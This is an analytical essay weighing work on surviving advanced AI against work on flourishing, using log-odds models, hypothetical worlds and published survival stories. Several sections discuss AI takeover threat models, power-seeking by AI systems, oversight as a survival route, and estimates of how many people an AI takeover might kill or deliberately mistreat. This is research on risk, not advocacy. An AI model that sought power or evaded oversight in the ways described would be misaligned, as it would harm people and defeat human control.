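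A p(doom) gives only the mean of a person's credences, so it tightly limits movability only when it is extreme. At a mean m of 1%, movability can be at most m(1 − m) = 0.0099 for a given α. At a mean of 50%, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, depending on the spread of the credences.

### Aiming at worlds of middling difficulty

Suppose the researcher choosing between alignment and sharing power has three hypotheses about how hard it is to survive advanced AI. The last column of the table below shows how much each hypothesis contributes to the total probability of survival.

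| World | Credence | Chance of survival | Credence × p(1 − p) | Share of movability | Share of surviving futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80% | 1% | 0.0079 | 23% | 5% |
| Middling | 10% | 50% | 0.0250 | 74% | 32% |
| Easy | 10% | 99% | 0.0010 | 3% | 63% |
| Total | 100% | 15.7% on average | 0.0339 | 100% | 100% |

She gives the middling world only a 10% chance, but it accounts for about 74% of the movability. A unit of effort does about 25 times as much there as in the hard world, which is only eight times as likely. If she chooses alignment, she should judge projects mainly by how well they would work in the middling world, even though she thinks she probably lives in the hard one.

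This advice depends heavily on the chance of survival in the hard world. If that chance were 5%, the hard world would contribute 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.038, or 59% of the movability, and the middling world would supply 39%. If it were 0.1%, the middling world would supply 93%. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 0.1% chance by intuition, and they might call both "almost hopeless".

People who plan alignment work have long disagreed about which futures to plan for. In *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, Ladish (2023) gave a 70% chance that AI much more powerful than human civilisation would arrive within 20 years. He nevertheless planned around a median of roughly 30 years, because he thought that in most futures where alignment succeeds, people secured extra time. Jackson Wagner replied that people should plan for futures in which humanity only just survives, because effort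 matters most there, just as a vote matters most in a close election.

The table supports Wagner. If the researcher considered only the futures in which humanity survives, she would give 63% of her attention to the easy world, where alignment research can add almost nothing. Ladish's advice does better if, as he stressed, people must work to get longer timelines.

One strategy can be hopeless in a world where more effort on another could decide the outcome. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes optimistic scenarios, where existing techniques are largely sufficient; intermediate ones, where safety takes a large scientific and engineering effort; and pessimistic ones, where safety is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic expected its research to have the greatest impact in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, it planned to collect evidence that safety techniques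 don't work and alert the world's institutions so they could prevent dangerous AI from being built. Alignment research has a very low α in such a world, but a campaign for a halt might have a high one.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts futures by political will. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% under Plan E, with almost no dedicated effort. He concentrates on Plan C, in which a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on the problem, and Plan D, in which a small team does what it can with little computing power. The S-shaped curve alone can't explain this choice, since p(1 − p) is 0.19 at Plan E's 25% chance of success and 0.07 at Plan A's 93%. But a technical plan can do little if hardly anyone will carry it out, and in Plan E the priority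 is to increase political will.

Researchers still don't know how hard alignment is. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks the possibilities by which technique would be sufficient. At the easy end, the main dangers are misuse, reckless developers and institutional mistakes, and at the hard end, alignment is probably impossible in practice. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger uses a scale that compares alignment to historical feats. He thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence has ruled this out. He thinks it would be easier, comparable to building the steam engine, if developers only had to train away bad behaviour they can detect. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, parts of the problem have proved easier than researchers feared. But Hubinger and Jan Leike, another alignment researcher,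 told the publication that nobody had yet tested the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than people. Good results on weaker systems would be likely whether alignment is easy or moderately hard, so researchers can't learn much from them about which is true.

### Comparing survival with flourishing

The log-odds model gives a third way to compare work on survival with work on flourishing. A unit of effort on flourishing raises F by α × F(1 − F), and this matters only if humanity survives, so its value is α × F(1 − F) × S. A unit of effort on survival is worth α × S(1 − S) × F. If α is the same for both, most of the terms cancel:

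value of work on flourishing ÷ value of work on survival = (1 − F) ÷ (1 − S)

With S at 80% and F at 10%, this ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. The next table compares it with the two ratios that MacAskill and Trammell use, with F still at 10%. A ratio above 1 favours flourishing.

| S | Equal percentage points | Equal shares of the problem | Equal log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 891 | 90 |
| 80% | 8 | 36 | 4.5 |
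| 50% | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

All three measures break even when S equals F, but they imply very different priorities when S is lower. If S is 1% and F is 10%, a percentage point of survival is worth ten times as much as a percentage point of flourishing, so a pessimist who counts in percentage points would strongly prioritize survival. But when survival is so unlikely, a unit of effort adds few points to it. S(1 − S) is 0.0099 and F(1 − F) is 0.09, so effort on survival adds about a ninth as many points as effort on flourishing. Since each of those points is worth ten times as much, the two kinds of effort are nearly equal in value.

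However low S falls, the log-odds ratio never drops below 1 − F. Work on survival can therefore be worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − F) times as much as work on flourishing, which is 1.1 times if F is 10% and twice if F is 50%. A very high p(doom) gives work on survival a large advantage only if F is also high or effort has more control over survival than over flourishing. The advantage of work on flourishing has no such limit, because 1 − S can shrink towards zero. When S is 1% and F is 10%, the two kinds of work are worth nearly the same, but neither achieves much. Survival work is then worth about 0.001 times α, compared with 0.025 times α when S is 50%.

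The two measures give 36 and 4.5 because they make different assumptions about unlikely outcomes. The framework of scale, neglectedness and tractability treats raising a chance from 98% to 99% as equal to raising it from 80% to 90%, since both halve the remaining problem. The second change adds ten times as many percentage points, so movability is ten times higher at 80% than at 98%. If effort adds equal amounts of log-odds, the share of the remaining problem that it solves is α × p, which is eight times larger for survival at 80% than for flourishing at 10%. Dividing 36 by 8 gives 4.5.

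The researcher began with S at 10% and F at 50%, so the log-odds ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56, and equal control would favour survival. She expected one career to add ten points to F and the other to add one point to S, which are log-odds increases of 0.41 and 0.11. Her choice depended on the assumption that she would have almost four times as much control over F as over S.

### Forethought's penalty for uncertainty

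The comparison so far treats S and F as known probabilities. If they are uncertain, the variance reduces how much effort can change each one, and the ranking shifts towards the one with the smaller reduction.

Moorhouse starts with the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics for someone who knows almost nothing about a probability. It is U-shaped, with most of the credence near 0% and 100%. He prefers it to a uniform distribution, which would make a chance below 1 in 10,000 about a thousand times less plausible than one between 45% and 55%. The Jeffreys prior has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125, so movability is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. That is half the value for a known 50% chance, so effort can still change a good deal even when the distribution makes the outcome look almost predetermined.

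Moorhouse then considers why civilisations might flourish. Very few will if value is a product of many independent factors, as in his toy model with MacAskill. But success might reinforce itself. A civilisation with good enough methods for correcting its beliefs would find the flaws in those methods, and one with institutions that people trust could use that trust to improve them. In the simplest version, every civilisation that reaches the threshold where success reinforces itself flourishes, and no others do. Moorhouse had to choose somewhat contrived numbers to produce clear peaks near both 0% and 100% chances of flourishing. His best guess puts most of the credence on chances close to zero and some on middling chances, with a small bump near 100%.

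Knowing that we live in this particular civilisation could make the distribution more polarised, if the fate of civilisations is mostly settled by the time they reach our level of technology. Moorhouse thinks the evidence points slightly the other way, because our world isn't obviously heading for a narrow-minded global government or a total loss of goodwill, but isn't conspicuously cautious and cooperative either. He ends with about 10% credence that the objective chance of flourishing lies between 10% and 95%.

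With this distribution, uncertainty lowers the expected movability of flourishing by about 60%. He expects a smaller penalty for survival because we have more evidence about it. Nuclear near-misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed. A way for humanity to survive is also easy to describe, such as holding most technology near its present level. Survival therefore looks about twice as good relative to flourishing as before, which implies a penalty for survival of about 20%. If the same correction applied to S at 80% and F at 10%, the ratio of 4.5 would fall to about 2.25 and still favour flourishing.

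For a pessimist, the correction can instead favour flourishing. In the example with three worlds, the mean chance of survival is 15.7% and m(1 − m) is 0.132, but expected movability is only 0.034 times α. That is a penalty of 74%, compared with Forethought's 60% penalty for flourishing. If survival and flourishing are independent and F is 10%, the ratio for known chances would be 0.9 ÷ 0.843 = 1.07 in favour of flourishing, and applying both penalties raises it to about 1.7. Someone who believes that alignment is either nearly impossible or nearly automatic should therefore expect less from alignment research than her average chance of survival suggests.

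These penalties come from subjective distributions that no experiment can check, since nobody can rerun history. Moorhouse thinks a factor of two is small when people are so uncertain, and that survival and flourishing may be too abstract to guide decisions closely. He recommends paying most attention to how promising particular projects are.

### When control varies

The formula with the variance also assumes that α doesn't depend on p. If it does, the calculation has to multiply p(1 − p) by each world's own α before averaging. In the three-world example, the hard world would supply more movability than the middling one if a unit of effort moved the log-odds a little more than three times as far there. That could happen if almost everyone worked on methods for easier worlds and left simple improvements for the hard world untried. Effort might instead move the log-odds less in the hard world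 because nobody has promising methods for it.

Control may also decline as work accumulates. In an earlier model, Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. Suppose alignment needs between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years of work, with each factor of ten equally likely. The chance of success is then a third after 10,000 person-years and two thirds after 100,000. If α were constant, one more person-year would be equally useful at both points, because p(1 − p) is the same. On the logarithmic model, it is only a tenth as useful at the later point, because the next factor of ten takes ten times as much work. The logistic curve with a constant α and the logarithmic model therefore give different estimates of how much the next person can contribute as a field grows.

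Neither calculation includes what people learn from trying. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies an agent who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. When an approach fails, the agent can't tell whether it was a bad idea or the problem is hard. An alignment team whose method fails faces the same uncertainty. If the method was bad, the team should try another, but if the problem is hard, the team may do more good working on something else.

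This makes information about difficulty valuable. Suppose the researcher has another career that would do 0.05 units of good in every world, while alignment research would do p(1 − p) units, or 0.034 on average. Choosing now, she should take the other career. But if she could first find out which world she is in, she would choose alignment in the middling world, where it does 0.25 units of good, and the other career elsewhere. She would then do 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.07 units of good on average, 40% more than by choosing now. Anthropic has named finding out which scenario we are in as one of its top priorities.

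### Optimism about the other factor

When S and F vary together across possible worlds, multiplying their averages can mislead. Forethought therefore recommends that people working on one factor act as though they were optimistic about the other. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and F is 2% in the first and 40% in the second. One project would raise the chance of survival by three percentage points, but only in the first world. Another would raise it by one point, but only in the second. The first project raises the average chance of survival more, but its expected value is 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0003, compared with 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.002 for the second.

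The same reasoning applies to work on flourishing, which pays off only if humanity survives. In the researcher's example, 63% of the futures where humanity survives are in the easy world, 32% in the middling world and 5% in the hard world. If her work on sharing power would help equally in any of these futures, she should design it mainly for the easy world, where survival was never in much doubt, even though she thinks that world is only 10% likely.

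## What the surviving worlds would be like

The researcher needs to be able to picture the easy world to design her work on flourishing for it. Someone who thinks survival is likely can do this fairly easily, because most surviving worlds are roughly what she already expects, and she can study them with her usual trends and models. But someone who puts S at 1% expects catastrophe, so she thinks humanity will survive only if something unexpected happens.

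A small group might use AI to seize power and then stop everyone else's research. Terrorists might destroy enough data centres to halt development, or a collapse of civilisation might destroy most human knowledge. These events would be terrible, but each could prevent anyone from building an AI that kills everybody. A person who thinks an AI catastrophe is 99% likely has to take them seriously, because they may make up much of the remaining 1%.

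This leads to an objection to working on flourishing when survival is unlikely, which applies even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than the middling ones. Surviving worlds would be harder to reason about than the worlds we expect, they would differ more from each other, and many would begin with an upheaval that wipes out earlier work. Multiplying S by F shows how much a better future would be worth, but not how hard it is to find anything that would make a strange future better.

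### Ordinary worlds and strange ones

Forecasts depend on assumptions that can fail in a strange world. Suppose scientists learn to copy human brains into computers by 2030. An economist who had used decades of wage data to predict the effects of a new tax would have little reason to trust the prediction, because the data came from a time when workers could not be copied.

However, the surviving worlds can be ordinary even if survival is unlikely. Developers start training a neural network from randomly chosen numbers, called its initial weights. Suppose that humanity's fate depends entirely on the initial weights of one training run, and that 1% of the possible draws lead to a safe system. Humanity then has only a 1% chance of surviving, but the surviving worlds are ordinary except for one lucky draw, with the governments, companies and laws that the researcher already knows.

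Whether most surviving worlds are ordinary or strange depends on how likely humanity is to survive by luck. Suppose the ordinary course of events has a 95% chance, and humanity then has a 1% chance of surviving by luck. The other 5% is the chance of an upheaval that stops AI development, after which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. Luck then adds 0.95 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and upheavals add 4, so about 81% of surviving worlds are strange. But if the chance of surviving by luck is 5%, luck adds 4.75 points, and ordinary worlds become a slight majority. Concluding that most surviving worlds are strange therefore requires a fairly confident estimate of a very small probability.

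The reason for her pessimism also matters. In the example with hard, middling and easy worlds, most of the surviving futures were in the easy world. Alignment could turn out to be easy without any change in politics or the economy, because its difficulty is a fact that nobody knows yet. A pessimist who is unsure about the difficulty can therefore expect many surviving worlds to look familiar. But if she is certain that alignment is practically impossible, she would expect humanity to survive only through a ban, a collapse or something equally drastic.

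### What survival implies about morality

Assuming survival can change a person's moral beliefs as well as her forecasts. Suppose the researcher wonders whether animals have as much moral weight as humans, and whether anyone can build a machine as intelligent as a human. Both answers may depend on whether humans are special, meaning that human minds have something other minds lack. She thinks there is a 40% chance that humans are special. The table shows what else she believes in each case.

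| | If humans are special | If humans are not special |
|---|---|---|
| Animals have equal moral weight | 20% | 85% |
| Human-level machines are impossible | 30% | 5% |

Her overall credence that animals have equal weight is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 59%. Suppose she also gives humanity a 90% chance of survival if human-level machines are impossible and a 1% chance otherwise. She treats the questions about animals and machines as independent once she has settled whether humans are special.

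If humans are special, the chance of survival is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 27.7%. If they are not, it is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.45%. The overall chance of survival is therefore 0.4 × 0.277 + 0.6 × 0.0545 = 14.35%. Worlds where humans are special account for 11.08 of those 14.35 percentage points (0.4 × 27.7). So if she assumes humanity survives, her credence that humans are special rises from 40% to 11.08 / 14.35, or about 77%. Her credence that animals have equal weight falls to 0.77 × 0.20 + 0.23 × 0.85, or about 35%.

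Almost all of this change comes from her pessimism about worlds where human-level machines are possible. If she gave survival an 80% chance in those worlds, assuming survival would lower her credence about animals only from 59% to 58.5%. Even if she gave it a 10% chance, her credence would fall only to 45%. Assuming survival gives a person no reason to change her credence about animals if she sees no connection between the limits of machines and the moral weight of animals.

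She should not apply the lower figure, 35%, to everything she does. Buying meat affects animals today whether or not humanity survives the century, so 59% is still the right credence for that choice. The 35% applies to projects that matter only if humanity survives, such as writing animal protections into the constitution of a future civilisation. She could reasonably campaign against factory farms now while giving animals less weight in her plans for the distant future, though most people would find that combination odd.

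### Routes to survival that call for opposite policies

A policy may help in one surviving world and do harm in another. Suppose a researcher expects governments to handle AI about as sensibly as they handle most things, and thinks this will lead to extinction. Humanity might survive because governments are wiser than she expects and, for example, act on early accidents with AI. It might also survive because they are more reckless and, for example, start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, destroying the industry that builds AI.

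She is considering a policy that would shift power from AI companies to national governments. Suppose it would add 4 points to the value of a future that wise governments had saved and subtract 6 points from one in which reckless governments had survived their own war. If 60% of surviving worlds are the first kind and the rest are the second, the policy's expected effect is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. The expected effect is a gain of 1 point if the share is 70% and a loss of 1 point if it is 50%. Two colleagues who differ only on this share can therefore disagree about whether to support or oppose the policy.

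A simple geometric model gives a reason to expect more of these conflicts when survival is unlikely. In the model, each possible world is a point on a flat map. The most likely world is at the centre, and likelihood falls with distance from it along a bell curve. Randomly placed markers stand for either extinction or survival, and each world has the fate of its nearest marker. If extinction covers most of the centre, the surviving worlds lie on scattered islands, which may be on opposite sides of the map. Two surviving worlds can then have less in common with each other than either has with the world at the centre.

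The effect depends on having several islands of surviving worlds, though. Suppose the worlds lie on a line, with the most expected one at zero and distances measured in standard deviations, a common measure of spread. If humanity survives only in worlds more than 2 units from zero in either direction, the chance of survival is about 4.6%, and the standard deviation among surviving worlds is 2.4, compared with 1 among all worlds. If humanity survives only above +2, the chance is 2.3% and the standard deviation is 0.34. Survival is even less likely in this case, but the surviving worlds are much more alike. A pessimist who sees only one route to survival can therefore plan for it in some detail, although relying on a single route has its dangers.

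With several routes, she has more worlds to think through before she can recommend anything, and she is more likely to find some where she can't tell whether her project does good or harm. Her colleagues may give the routes different probabilities, so they may be unable to agree on a policy even if they all want a better future. She could reduce these problems by making a policy depend on the circumstances, for instance by giving governments new powers only if they had already acted on warnings. But she can write such conditions only for the routes she has thought of.

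### Upheavals that wipe out earlier work

If the researcher thinks that present policies lead to extinction, most surviving worlds are probably ones where something disrupted those policies. A law she helps to pass may ordinarily shape later laws and have effects for decades, but a tax on AI companies' profits does little good after a coup, or after a war that destroys those companies.

Before she allowed for this, her comparison favoured work on sharing power over alignment research by 1.0 to 0.5. If an upheaval wipes out her power-sharing work in 70% of the safe worlds, the value of that work falls from 1.0 to 0.3, and alignment research becomes the better choice. The ranking changes if upheavals wipe out the work in more than half of those worlds.

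Some work would probably outlast a law. A good study of how to write a constitution could help whoever writes one after a collapse, if a copy survives and someone trusts it. But the collapse might also change what a good constitution should contain.

MacAskill and Trammell accept a similar discount in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). Some problems, such as the governance of deep space, will arise late in the transition to advanced AI, so early work on them is more likely to prove irrelevant or have unpredictable effects. They think that in many cases the expected value would still be very high after a 90% cut. Such a cut would reduce their ratio of 36 in favour of flourishing to 3.6. For a pessimist with S at 1% and F at 10%, equal progress in log-odds made the two kinds of work almost equally valuable, so the same cut would leave work on survival about 11 times as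 valuable as work on flourishing.

Assuming survival can also make work on flourishing look more practical. Forethought thinks one of the strongest objections to this work is that it might not pay off before superintelligence arrives, and expects the most neglected areas to look better if human-level AI is at least three years away. If slow progress makes survival more likely, it is more common among surviving worlds than among all worlds. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, with a 5% chance of survival if progress is fast and 15% if it is slow. Slow progress then accounts for three quarters of the surviving worlds, so someone who assumes survival can plan for more time than they expect to have.

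### Four survival stories

How strange and varied the surviving worlds are depends on how humanity could survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne derive a list of ways from a simple argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Each premise can fail in two main ways, which gives four stories.

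| Story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress, talent and money all suggest that AI will keep improving | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | Everyone has to agree, although each party gains by continuing | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
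| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts to control AI create conflict | Cooperate with AI systems, so that they are content to live alongside people |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity | Ever more powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards | Prevent accidents and monitor AI systems closely |

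These stories cover a few thousand years, which makes the plateaus in AI progress hard to achieve. Critics of today's AI systems sometimes argue that developers will run out of human-written text to train on, or that larger language models will never learn to plan. As Cappelen and colleagues point out, such obstacles may be better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few millennia. Even without superintelligence, millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity if people put them in charge of much of its economy and weapons.

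A ban would have to last just as long, so a pause in training by one company wouldn't be enough. Governments might allow current systems and forbid more powerful ones, but they would struggle to define the limit clearly. They could ban machine learning altogether, or even outlaw programming languages. To enforce a ban, they could sign a treaty like the one on chemical weapons or monitor the specialised chips needed to train AI. A strong taboo, like the one against human cloning, might also help.

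The four futures would need very different kinds of work on flourishing. After a technical plateau, the economy may still need most of its workers, and the researcher's plans for sharing machines' output would matter much less. After a ban, the most important question might be who controls the inspectors. Alignment would make her original questions about ownership and power urgent. Oversight would give some people both powerful AI and the means to switch it off. She would then need to ask who those people are and whether the AI systems have interests of their own.

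The advice in the table can conflict even before anyone knows which story is true. In the alignment story, plans to control AI are one source of conflict, so strict oversight might make AI systems less willing to cooperate. A serious accident would be a failure of oversight, but it could create the political support that a ban needs. People who work on one route should therefore check how their work affects the others.

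Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, with catastrophe only if all four fail. They ask how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed. Suppose that chance is 2.5% for every layer. The chance that all four fail is then 0.975⁴, or 90.4%, so S is 9.6%, close to the researcher's own estimate. Each story accounts for about a quarter of the surviving worlds, so she has no single future to plan for. If alignment instead has a 40% chance of working and the other layers stay at 2.5%, S rises to 44%, and alignment accounts for 86% of those worlds.

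In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies to the case against the alignment story by arguing that a conflict between the goals of AI systems and those of humans does not imply that the systems will destroy humanity. Nation states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict with people, but nobody would conclude from this alone that states will destroy humanity. To make such a claim plausible, someone would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of leaders willing to use them.

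A common answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems will seek power whatever their goals, because power helps with almost any goal. Svarc considers this too weak to support the conclusion, because it leaves open how much power a system will seek and what it will give up to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always best for him. The pessimist needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI system does best by pursuing power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in the original paper.

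He also doubts that the failures of current training methods show as much as Cappelen and colleagues suggest. They cite research on systems that learn an unintended goal despite correct feedback in training. In one example, a language model had learned to ask for missing values before working out a sum, and it still asked a needless question when no values were missing. That is very different from wanting to destroy humanity, and the researchers who collected the examples had designed many of them to produce this kind of failure.

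The comparison with states is limited because states depend on living people for taxes and soldiers, while a powerful AI might not need anyone. Svarc also doesn't claim to know what future AI systems will want. But if he is right that the objections leave the alignment story largely intact, we should expect that story to hold in a larger share of the surviving worlds, and those worlds are less varied than a pessimist would expect.

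Survival would not guarantee a good future. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as not surviving if it goes extinct, if its population suffers a drastic and lasting fall, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. By this definition, humanity survives in a world where AI systems hold all political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. In such a world, F would depend heavily on how the AI systems used the rest of the universe.

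### Whether saved worlds are good ones

In some surviving worlds, humanity would have survived without anyone's help, while in others it survives only because somebody prevented a catastrophe. The value of work on survival depends on how good this second group, the saved worlds, turns out to be, and they may be better or worse than the other surviving worlds.

A civilisation that manages dangerous technology well is likely to manage other things well too, so there is good reason to expect worlds that needed a rescue to be worse. Forethought expects survival and flourishing to be correlated because both depend on general competence, although it gives more weight to the possibility that flourishing is very hard. If the correlation is strong, a world that needed a rescue is probably badly run, and its future may not be worth much.

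MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. Across both states, F averages 10% and the risk averages 20%. Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our work. The probability that we are in the badly run state is then 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%. Expected flourishing falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe did only about a fifth as much good as we would estimate from the average of 10%.

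That 10% is an unconditional average, which weights both states equally. But F is conditional on survival, and the well-run state survives more often. Weighting each state by its chance of survival gives (0.98 × 19% + 0.62 × 1%) ÷ (0.98 + 0.62), or about 12%. The proper comparison is therefore 12% for surviving worlds in general against 1.9% for saved ones, a slightly larger difference than in the original example.

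The figure of 1.9% also depends on the work removing the same share of the risk in both states. If the work instead adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival in both, movability favours the well-run state slightly more, and expected flourishing in saved worlds is 2.4%. The next table compares the original example with a pessimistic version in which the risk is 81% in the well-run state and 99% in the badly run one.

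| | Risk of 2% or 38% (S = 80%) | Risk of 81% or 99% (S = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average F across both states | 10% | 10% |
| F given survival | 12% | 18.1% |
| F in saved worlds, if the work removes an equal share of the risk | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| F in saved worlds, if the work adds equal log-odds | 2.4% | 17.9% |

For a pessimist, the fact that a world needed saving is weak evidence about what it is like, because nearly every world needs saving. If the work removes the same share of the risk everywhere, saved worlds are still only half as good as surviving worlds in general. But if it adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival everywhere, it barely reduces the risk in a badly run world where that risk is 99%, and nearly all the worlds it saves are well run. The argument that saved worlds are bad ones is therefore much weaker for someone with a high p(doom) than for MacAskill and Trammell,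 who expect humanity to survive.

It is also weaker if the two states are closer together. Suppose the well-run state has an F of 12% and a risk of 15%, while the badly run state has an F of 8% and a risk of 25%. If the work removes the same share of the risk in each state, expected flourishing is 10.1% given survival and 9.5% in saved worlds. Nobody has measured how closely competence at avoiding catastrophe correlates with competence at building a good future, so the fall to 1.9% illustrates what a very strong correlation would do.

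MacAskill and Trammell also describe a correlation that would make saved worlds better than average. Nobody knows how much an AI system could achieve with a given amount of computation if its algorithms were as efficient as possible. If the limit is very high, AI could become dangerous more quickly, which raises the risk of a takeover, but a surviving civilisation could also produce more value with each unit of computation. Worlds that needed saving from an AI takeover are therefore more likely to be ones where the future could be more valuable.

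Suppose there is a 50% chance that efficient algorithms are possible. If they are, the risk is 30% and a surviving future is worth 40 units. If they are not, the risk is 10% and a surviving future is worth 10 units. Surviving worlds are then worth about 23 units on average. If the work removes the same share of the risk in both cases, three quarters of the worlds it saves have efficient algorithms, so saved worlds are worth an average of 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 32.5 units. Forethought thinks the argument from competence is stronger, because it is unclear how closely efficiency is related to risk or to the value of the future, but it accepts that this is debatable.

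Competence may not always favour flourishing either. Rivalry between companies and between states makes AI more dangerous, so a single world authority might improve the chance of survival. But societies with many competing centres of power have often done better than centralised ones, and a world under one authority might flourish less. The historical record is hard to interpret, because how well today's decentralised world has done depends on how much weight we give to its treatment of animals and the dangers it has created. Still, if humanity survives through a ban that only a world government could enforce, the surviving worlds could be worse than the worlds that were lost.

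These correlations also affect which risk-reducing projects to choose. If saved worlds are likely to be badly run, the researcher can look for work that would help in well-run ones. This follows Forethought's rule of acting as though the other factor will turn out well. In MacAskill and Trammell's example, cutting the risk in the badly run state from 38% to 37% adds 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 to the value of the future. Cutting the risk in the well-run state from 2% to 1.9% adds 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.19 = 0.000095, almost twice as much from a reduction one-tenth the size. A safety measure that only a competent government would adopt could therefore be worth more than one designed for a reckless government, even though the reckless government is far more likely to need help.

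## What the futures without survival are worth

Preventing a catastrophe replaces a failed future with a surviving one, so the benefit depends on what each is worth. MacAskill and Trammell's model of S times F sets failed futures at zero. If D stands for their expected value, on the same scale as F, the full sum is

expected value = S × F + (1 − S) × D

Someone who puts S at 5% and F at 20% expects a value of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 from worlds where humanity survives. Raising D from zero to one percentage point would add 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, which nearly doubles the total. Starting from F at 20% and D at zero, the next table shows how much one more percentage point of each factor adds, in percentage points of the value of the best feasible future.

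| S | One more point of S | One more point of F | One more point of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If S is 5%, raising D by about a fifth of a point does as much good as raising S by a whole point. For an optimist who puts S at 80%, D would have to rise by a whole point to do as much good as a one-point rise in S.

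One point of D is a lot, though. If value grows in proportion to resources, then to add one point, an AI that had taken over would have to use 1% of all reachable resources as well as anyone could. An AI that spared Earth and wasted the rest would add far less than a billionth of a point.

Much smaller values of D can still matter to an extreme pessimist. Forethought allows failed futures to be worth up to 0.1 percentage points above or below zero. If S is 1% and F is 10%, even that could nearly cancel or double what surviving worlds contribute. Most people would call a future that achieves 1% of its potential a failure, and under that looser definition D matters at lower levels of risk too.

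### What an AI might do with the universe

The value of a future under AI control depends on what the AI does with it. If it fills the reachable universe with conscious AIs that enjoy their lives, D could be well above zero. Raising the chance of survival by one point adds F − D, so with F at 20%, a D of 5% would cut the long-term benefit of preventing a takeover by a quarter. If D equalled F, the only reason to prevent a takeover would be its effect on people alive today. Greenblatt thinks keeping unaligned AI from controlling resources makes sense even on a utilitarian view that judges futures by their scale.

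An AI that takes over might create suffering on a vast scale. The value of the future without survival (D) would then be negative, and the gain from survival would be greater than the value of the future with survival (F). If F is 20% and D is −10%, preventing a takeover is worth 20 − (−10) = 30 percentage points.

D is an average, so a small share of terrible futures can dominate it. If 1% of failed futures are as bad as the best feasible future is good, and the rest are worth nothing, D is −1%. With S at 5% and F at 20%, failed futures then contribute −0.0095, which cancels nearly all of the 0.01 from futures where humanity survives. Halving the share of terrible futures would add 0.00475, as much as raising S by about 2.3 points. Terrible futures would count for even more on ethical views that give priority to suffering.

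Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes two ways an AI might come to deliberately mistreat people. People are prominent in training, so an AI might end up with odd preferences about what happens to them. That could make the future somewhat worse than nothing, though he expects it to be much less bad than suffering produced as efficiently as possible. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, which he thinks would probably be worse than death. He considers deliberate harm unlikely but possible.

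A pessimist who takes these dangers seriously has reason to look for work that would make an uncontrolled AI less cruel. Such work might try to keep training from instilling strong preferences about people, or to make AI systems less willing to carry out threats. It would help mainly if alignment fails. Preventing a takeover would remove the same dangers, so a negative D strengthens the case for both kinds of work. The choice between them depends on how much progress a year of effort would make on each.

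### Whether people would survive a takeover

A takeover might also leave many people alive. Greenblatt guesses that it would kill about half of the people alive at the time. He puts the chance that it would lead to human extinction at about 25%, with about 15 percentage points from industrial expansion, 4 from AIs that want people dead and 5 from the takeover itself. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half.

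An AI that was indifferent to people would probably kill them as a side effect of building factories and power plants, for instance by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt expects that keeping them alive would slow the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The AI's motive for sparing people could be a trace of concern for them or the hope of a reward from someone else. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to spare people at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive would be too weak at about 20%, which leaves a roughly 70% chance that they have a strong enough one.

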